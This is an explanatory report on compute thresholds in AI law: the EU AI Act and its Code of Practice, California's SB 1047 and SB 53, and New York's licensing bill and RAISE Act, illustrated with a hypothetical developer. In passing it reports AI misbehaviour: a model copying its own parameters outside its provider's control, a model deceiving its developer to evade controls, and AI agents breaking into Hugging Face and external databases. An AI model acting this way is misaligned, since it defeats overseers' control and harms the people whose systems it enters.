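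The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. It must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Commission interprets this duty broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters outside the provider's control.

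Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests these duties require or how much risk is acceptable. Much of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the duties and has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing is therefore probably easier for most companies.

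Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Commitment 8 of the Code also requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this allocation as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a checklist for companies. Quillback would have to name the people who manage its model's risks and the people who check on them, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework.

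### Why this is neither a licence nor a cap

The Act doesn't require a company to get permission before training a model above 10^25 operations, and it sets no higher threshold at which training becomes illegal. If Quillback planned a run ten times larger, it would have the same kinds of duties, although it might find the risks harder to assess and reduce.

The strongest argument that the system is a de facto licence is the European Commission's enforcement powers. The Commission says it can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, issue fines, and request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission used the last of these powers, Quillback could lose its European customers, just as it could if an official revoked a licence.

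The Commission's powers still differ from a licensing system. Unlike a licence applicant, a provider under the AI Act can train and release its model without waiting for approval, and the Commission has to open a case if it wants to intervene. Market authorities can likewise order the recall of a dangerous toaster, even though toasters don't need a licence. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market also doesn't forbid the company to keep training it or to sell it elsewhere.

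The comparison with a cap is even weaker, because the size of the training run doesn't decide whether the Commission can order a withdrawal. The compute threshold determines which providers have the extra duties, and sanctions depend on how a provider handles those duties. The Commission could act against a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations whose provider neglected security, and leave a much larger one alone.

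In practice the difference may be smaller. The Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" while a company is training a model with systemic risk, partly so that the model can reach the market on time. A cautious company might wait to launch until it had answered the AI Office's concerns, which would make the dialogue somewhat like a pre-launch review. But the company could still launch despite the officials' doubts and defend its decision later. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under a licensing law, a regulator would make that decision.

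### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. It spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it says these remain its first choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers under Article 101 up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Quillback, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, which is less than Heim and Koessler's estimate of the rental cost of one training run at 10^26 operations.

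Shortly before the Commission's new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups then urged the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, thought the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

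The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The first, whose recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Only the first set relates closely to the 10^25 threshold. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

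The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the recipients also included Chinese companies, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It has also been recruiting experts for a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

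Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This transition can also cover later versions, because the Commission treats every version that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. For example, if a company released a model in June 2025, improved it with reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name in September 2026, the new product could still benefit from the transition, even if it were much more capable than the original. If the company instead started a new pre-training run for a similar product, it would have to comply at once. Outsiders may be unable to tell which case applies because, as the Commission acknowledges, the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

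### Choosing and changing the number

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, without a compute threshold. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the Act in December. Stricter rules for the most capable models were a middle position between these two proposals, and the negotiators needed a way to define that class.

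The reason they chose 10^25 is less clear. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that the Act "initially" sets this threshold to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues say only that this was "likely" the purpose. The number fits that purpose, since GPT-4, the best-known leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figure. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market, while 10^24 would have covered models well below the leading ones. These accounts don't show who, if anyone, pushed for a higher or lower number.

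The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under a power in existing legislation, and Parliament or the Council can object before it takes effect. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and to revise the criteria in Annex XIII.

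The threshold has not changed so far. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the consolidated text with those amendments still has 10^25 in Article 51.

Erben and colleagues made the most specific proposal for change, recommending that the threshold be raised to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models for the AI Office to examine thoroughly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 was very uncertain. Across three dates up to August 2026, it ranged from 25, which a regulator might manage, to 2,007, which it clearly couldn't.

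They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at one tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run took 6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25. It would then rise as the leading companies trained larger models, without a new decision each time. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' runs to tell whether the law covered its own, and companies seldom publish those figures.

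Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. It should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to give the AI Office an early look at the most advanced models, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, because better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't give a direction. Its reference to the state of the art and its comparison with the most advanced models fit the first aim better. Erben and colleagues also prefer that aim, partly because they think compute tracks a fixed level of ability poorly over time.

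A threshold of 10^26 would match California's and New York's, and Quillback's model would still exceed it. The roughly fifteen models that Epoch AI placed between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026 would no longer fall under the presumption. The Commission could still designate any of them, but it would have to justify each designation.

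## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California's legislature first adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties. SB 1047 would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lets the company decide how to handle such risks, but requires the largest developers to publish their approach and follow it.

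### Which models SB 1047 covered

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Legislators rewrote it many times before both houses passed it at the end of August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists two sets of amendments in that month alone. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

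The cost condition could have changed which models the bill covered. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have cost $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computation had then halved in two years, that figure would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. Quillback's run of 2 × 10^26 would have met both conditions at the original price but only the operations condition at the lower one. At prices well above Heim and Koessler's estimate, the number of operations would have determined whether a model was covered.

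SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A wealthy company that retrains someone else's model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have had the full duties under SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same wording as New York's law, so both exclude this company from their definition of a frontier developer.

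The bill also gave the original developer duties for modified copies of its model, which it called derivatives. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies included only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. A copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards would then have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This was probably a drafting error, since the developer still had to plan tests for the risks of such changes.

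From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute thresholds by regulation and updated them every year. The two dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. So the agency could have lowered the 10^26 threshold, but a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would still not have been covered.

### What the final bill required

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and other harms of comparable gravity. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical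 infrastructure, or from a model operating with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a human did them. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and all derivatives under its control. If Quillback had published its model's parameters, it wouldn't have had to switch off the copies on other people's computers. Critics still called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

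Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to assess after training whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything but training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing an official's approval in advance, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court.

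From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For Quillback, at Heim and Koessler's price, the maximum would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

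SB 1047 also covered companies that rent out chips, whereas SB 53, as CSIS points out, imposes obligations only on developers. SB 1047 would have required the operator of a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to record the identity, business purpose and means of payment of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. These records would have given the state a way to learn of large training runs without relying on developers' honesty.

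### The April draft and what amendments removed

In the spring of 2024, the bill came closer to a licensing law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a state entity that would oversee the development of these models. The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), named this entity the Frontier Model Division and placed it in the Department of Technology.

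Under the April draft, a developer could decide before training that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon. It could rely on a comparison with a smaller model that clearly lacked such capabilities, provided its own model would score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. It then had to send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, that explained the basis for its decision.

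A developer without an exemption had to implement all relevant guidance from the Division and the federal standards institute before it started training. It had to give the Division its safety protocol, which had to meet any additional criteria in the Division's guidance. It also had to certify its compliance every year, again under penalty of perjury. The Division could charge fees for these filings. The draft also forbade a developer to start training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person or the model itself could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

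This still wasn't a licence, because developers wouldn't have needed the Division's approval to train a model. Quillback could have sent its protocol on Monday and started training on Tuesday. But the Division would have written rules that developers had to satisfy before training, and those rules could have included much of what regulators usually put in licence conditions. The bar on training would also have been hard to apply, because a developer would have had to judge the dangers of a model that didn't yet exist.

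Earlier versions required a developer to consider, before training, whether it could make such a finding about its model's safety. The amendment of 16 April made this optional.

By late August, the legislature had removed the Division, the exemption, the certifications under penalty of perjury, the fees and the bar on starting to train. Developers only had to consider official guidance. The final bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics and experts on safety and weapons. The board would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance but would have had no role in individual training runs.

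The definition of a covered model also changed. The April draft had no cost condition and covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any smaller model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If better algorithms had allowed a model to reach that performance with 3 × 10^25 operations by 2026, the law would have applied to it. The effective threshold would therefore have fallen as methods improved, whereas the cost condition in the final bill would have raised it as computation became cheaper. The April version would have been hard to apply, because developers would have needed to know how well a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations performed, and hardly any model of that size existed.

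### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

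He accepted much of Wiener's case, however. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols must be adopted, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 would lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more models, but if it burdens innovation, it should cover fewer or impose lighter requirements. A law based on how people use a system might cover a small model that helps a hospital diagnose patients but leave out an unreleased model trained with 10^27 operations, even though thieves could steal it.

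The message also made the final bill sound more intrusive than it was. Newsom described the Board of Frontier Models as overseeing the models' development, which fits the spring drafts better than the final text. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the message, Zvi says the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the safety protocol fairly but understates the bar on release and the yearly audits.

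Before the veto, Wiener defended the bill by pointing to its cost thresholds, which he said would exempt most smaller start-ups. He also argued that California had to act because Congress had been slow to regulate technology, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). After the veto, he said that companies building a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that he called the decision a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

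### The expert report and the making of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an analysis of the risks and capabilities of leading AI models, headed by academics including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models carried out this work and published its final report in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

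Wiener introduced SB 53 before the report came out, on 7 January 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The report then influenced amendments to the bill. In the enacted text, legislators credit the working group with sound principles. They also note that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail. The law's main measures are published safety practices, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which the report had recommended or discussed.

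The report had less effect on outside assessment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025) explains that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to answer the bill's opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Finally, they removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered.

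Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee acknowledged that some of these groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the last changes.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it used the kind of threshold he had criticised when he vetoed SB 1047 the year before. Its threshold doesn't depend on where a model is deployed or whether it handles sensitive data, and it excludes small models, however specialised. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. Since SB 53 kept this kind of threshold but imposed lighter duties, SB 1047's heavier duties probably had more to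 do with the veto than Newsom's veto message suggests.

### Which duties apply to which developers

Like New York's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier models and their developers by a threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no cost condition. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

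| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
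| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those employees an anonymous internal channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Not provided for | Yes |

Most of the law therefore applies only to a company that exceeds both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, points out. The basic transparency report has to include only a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. A developer can include all this in the technical documentation it publishes with a new model.

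Quillback, as a large frontier developer, must write a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, addresses that risk, protects the model's parameters and responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

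SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so it has no counterpart to SB 1047's bar on release. Quillback could lawfully release a model after disclosing a serious risk, as long as it followed its own framework. But if that framework says outside experts will test whether each model could help with biological weapons, releasing a model without those tests is a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less or to phrase their promises vaguely, since an honest company with a detailed framework is easier to catch in a breach than one whose framework commits it to almost nothing.

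The framework must also cover internal model use. If Quillback trains a model and keeps it for its own research, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model to anyone else. It must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

SB 53's incident reporting is narrower than SB 1047's would have been. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If thieves copied Quillback's parameters, SB 1047 would have required a report whenever the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophe follows. The state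 may therefore learn of a stolen model only when it is too late to prevent the harm. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident in which nobody has yet been hurt, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each violation. For Quillback, with revenue of $2 billion, that maximum is 0.05% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published its transparency report would break the law but face no civil penalty under SB 53. Employees can sue a developer of either size for retaliation.

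Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will train models with just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. SB 53 makes the second tactic harder by counting affiliates' revenue. Brookings also expects the law to work as a national standard in practice, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state.

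### Reviewing the definitions

Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented this review as a way to keep the law responsive to technical change. The department can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its threshold by regulation, and the European Commission can change the EU's by delegated act.

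SB 53 requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and to align the definition with federal law where that serves the purposes of the act. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favour counting operations, since they largely match the practical reasons for using compute as a measure. The department may well recommend a different threshold, but it would have difficulty recommending a capability test in place of compute.

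### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published that November, examines the law's implementation. It describes the law as a critical first step and credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The study is well informed but not detached. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 expert report. Two of the other writers have since joined the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic respectively, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

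Some basic questions about the law were still open after more than ten months. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California's early choices include which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

Even with a clear numerical threshold, it can be hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers. The law doesn't require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed 10^26 operations, and the transparency report doesn't have to include the training compute. If a company publishes no framework, officials can't tell from that alone whether it is breaking the law or was never covered. The EU's duty to notify the Commission is meant to avoid this problem. SB 1047 would also have reduced it, through yearly statements of compliance and checks on cloud customers.

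Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law's provisions for verification are weaker than those for company risk management and disclosure. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. But SB 53 omits the clause in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General see the full version on request. It also doesn't require outside audits, so officials depend heavily on incident reports, whistleblowers and whatever evidence they can obtain in a lawsuit. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

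They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. During the law's first year, they write, models were documented finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to external databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report such a break-in if nobody was injured, the damage fell short of a catastrophe and the model had not deceived its own developer. The state's channel for incident reports may therefore miss some of the events from which legislators could learn most about the technology.

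From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from whistleblowers. These will provide the first official figures and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

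## New York: the licensing bill and the RAISE Act

New York's legislators have proposed a licence for AI systems and enacted a duty to register. The licensing bill, which is still in committee, contains no compute threshold. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids the largest developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement and paid a fee. This is registration rather than licensing because nothing in the text lets the state reject a complete filing.

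### Who would need a licence

The licensing bill first appeared in 2023 as A8195. Assembly member Clyde Vanel and two colleagues reintroduced it in January 2025 as A3356. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) defines an "advanced" system as any software that autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence. A system is high-risk if it can significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, or physical or mental wellbeing, or if it has significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment.

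The bill lists ten kinds of system that always count as high-risk. They include autonomous weapons and systems that influence medical diagnosis, steer vehicles, control water or electricity supplies, score people's credit, profile people psychologically for advertising, help government agencies make decisions, or interpret brain activity.

A company could build and test most of these systems without permission, but under section 511 it would need a licence from New York's secretary of state before the system performed its intended function in the state. It would then need a supplemental licence for each further high-risk system it developed.

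The rule for autonomous weapons is stricter. A company would need a licence to develop one in New York and would have to describe the project to the secretary before active development began. The secretary could order the company to stop if the weapon seemed highly likely to violate the bill's ethical code or to be a system the bill prohibits.

The amount of compute used in training does not affect whether a licence is required. A bank would need a licence to operate a credit-scoring program that might take 10^15 operations to train, which one Nvidia A100 could perform in about three seconds at its rated speed. Quillback, the hypothetical company with a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, could complete that run without a licence. It would probably need one to offer the finished model as a chatbot, since people would use it for medical questions and government work, but the same would be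 true if the run had been a thousand times smaller.

Even that is uncertain, because the list covers systems "designed to" do these things "on purpose or without purpose", and designing a system to do something implies a purpose. The words "without purpose" may be meant to cover a chatbot that people happen to consult about their illnesses, but a court could also read the list as limited to software built for medicine.

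In his veto message on California's SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill's requirements applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk environment. New York's licensing bill has the opposite weakness because its requirements depend almost entirely on use. It would require licences for a great deal of ordinary software, but a company could train a very powerful model and keep it in-house for months, exposed to theft, before the general licensing rule applied.

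The bill also has an unusual rule that treats the platform that hosts publicly available source code as the software's operator. Hugging Face would therefore probably need licences for high-risk systems that other people built and uploaded.

### Refusal, revocation and prohibited systems

An applicant would have to identify its officers and describe every known general use of its system, under oath. The secretary could refuse a licence if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, did not inspire public confidence that the business would be honest, fair and efficient. The bill sets no level of safety that the system itself must reach to get a licence, although the secretary generally couldn't license a prohibited one. An advisory council of officials and industry representatives could recommend refusing a licence or changing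 the system, but its advice wouldn't bind the secretary.

The secretary could revoke or suspend a licence if the company broke any provision of the article, failed to file its reports, ignored a demand or didn't pay what it owed. The secretary could also do so because of any fact that would clearly have justified refusing the licence. If there were a substantial risk of public harm, the secretary could suspend the licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing.

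Each licensed operator would also need an ethics and risk management board of at least five people, none of them a member, officer or director of the company. Every year the board would have to report all possible uses of the system, "whether likely or unlikely", assess the potential harm from each use regardless of its probability, and include a plan for reducing each risk. A bank might manage this for a credit-scoring program, but Quillback's board could never list everything people might do with a general-purpose chatbot. Board members who misrepresented the risks would commit a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in prison.

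A licensed company would need written approval before releasing a change to its source code that altered how the system made decisions or gave it new functions. If the secretary didn't respond within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the change would count as approved. Reviewing a complete rewrite could take 180 business days, or about eight months, and the secretary could extend the review by up to 180 more days. These rules suit conventional software better than AI models. Further training changes a model's parameters and may not change its source code, so a developer could make a model far more capable without clearly needing approval.

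A developer would need the secretary's written authorisation to let the source code of a high-risk system spread so widely that nobody could control its use. An employee who deliberately did so without authorisation would commit a felony.

Part D prohibits five kinds of system outright. A company could not develop or operate software that:

- uses subliminal techniques to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause harm;
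- inflicts physical or emotional harm without a valid law-enforcement or self-defence purpose;
- predicts what individuals will do and acts on the predictions in ways that unjustifiably infringe their liberty or other interests;
- obtains or spreads sensitive personal information in violation of privacy, security or hacking laws;
- controls an autonomous weapon without meaningful human supervision.

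The last item overlaps with the weapons that need a development licence, which are those that can act "without meaningful human intervention". The difference seems to be whether a person could intervene, so a developer could apply for a licence for a drone that can attack on its own if a soldier can override it, but a drone that nobody can override is prohibited. The secretary could make exceptions to Part D only for systems that the state developed and used, or that it supervised continuously, and only after a public hearing.

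A3356 is a licensing bill with some prohibitions attached, judged by the three questions that separate the kinds of legal consequence. It requires permission before development only for weapons, and it sets no cap on compute. The secretary can refuse permission, even though the bill calls the duty to apply for a licence a duty to "register".

According to LegiList's *A 3356*, the bill is with the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, and the last recorded action was on 7 January 2026. The legislative session covers 2025 and 2026, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026.

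### From the June 2025 bill to the final RAISE Act

The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

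The rewrite was a chapter amendment, a bill that changes one the governor has already signed. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The first version was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul didn't sign it until 27 March. On a literal count, the first version may therefore have been in force for about a week, although there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

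| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cost condition for the model | More than $100 million of compute | None |
| Distilled models | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with the full duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
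| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* sets out the thresholds in the June version, and JD Supra gives its penalties. Guides published in the months between the two signatures need careful reading. Another Mondaq article, also titled *New York's RAISE Act*, combines the $500 million revenue tier with the $100 million cost condition and the distillation clause, but these provisions never became law together.

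The final version has no cost condition, so it covers some models that the June version would have excluded. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $84 million, which is too little to meet the June version's cost condition.

However, the final version is much lighter for companies with modest revenue. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue raises money from investors and spends $140 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the June 2025 version, it would have had the same duties as the largest companies. Under the final Act, it has only a smaller developer's duties, such as the basic transparency report and incident reports, and the attorney general can't seek the Act's civil penalties against it.

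The June version's second definition of a frontier model covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if their capabilities were similar or equivalent. At the same price of compute, the $5 million condition corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold. Under the final version, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so distillation is an easier way to stay outside the law.

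The largest change to developers' duties concerns release. The June version required developers to test a model before deployment and forbade release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Act did not define how much risk was unreasonable. Like SB 1047's bar on release, this was not a licence, because the developer would have made the first judgement of the risk.

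The final version drops this limit and, like California's SB 53, lets Quillback decide in its own published framework how much risk is acceptable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Quillback can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

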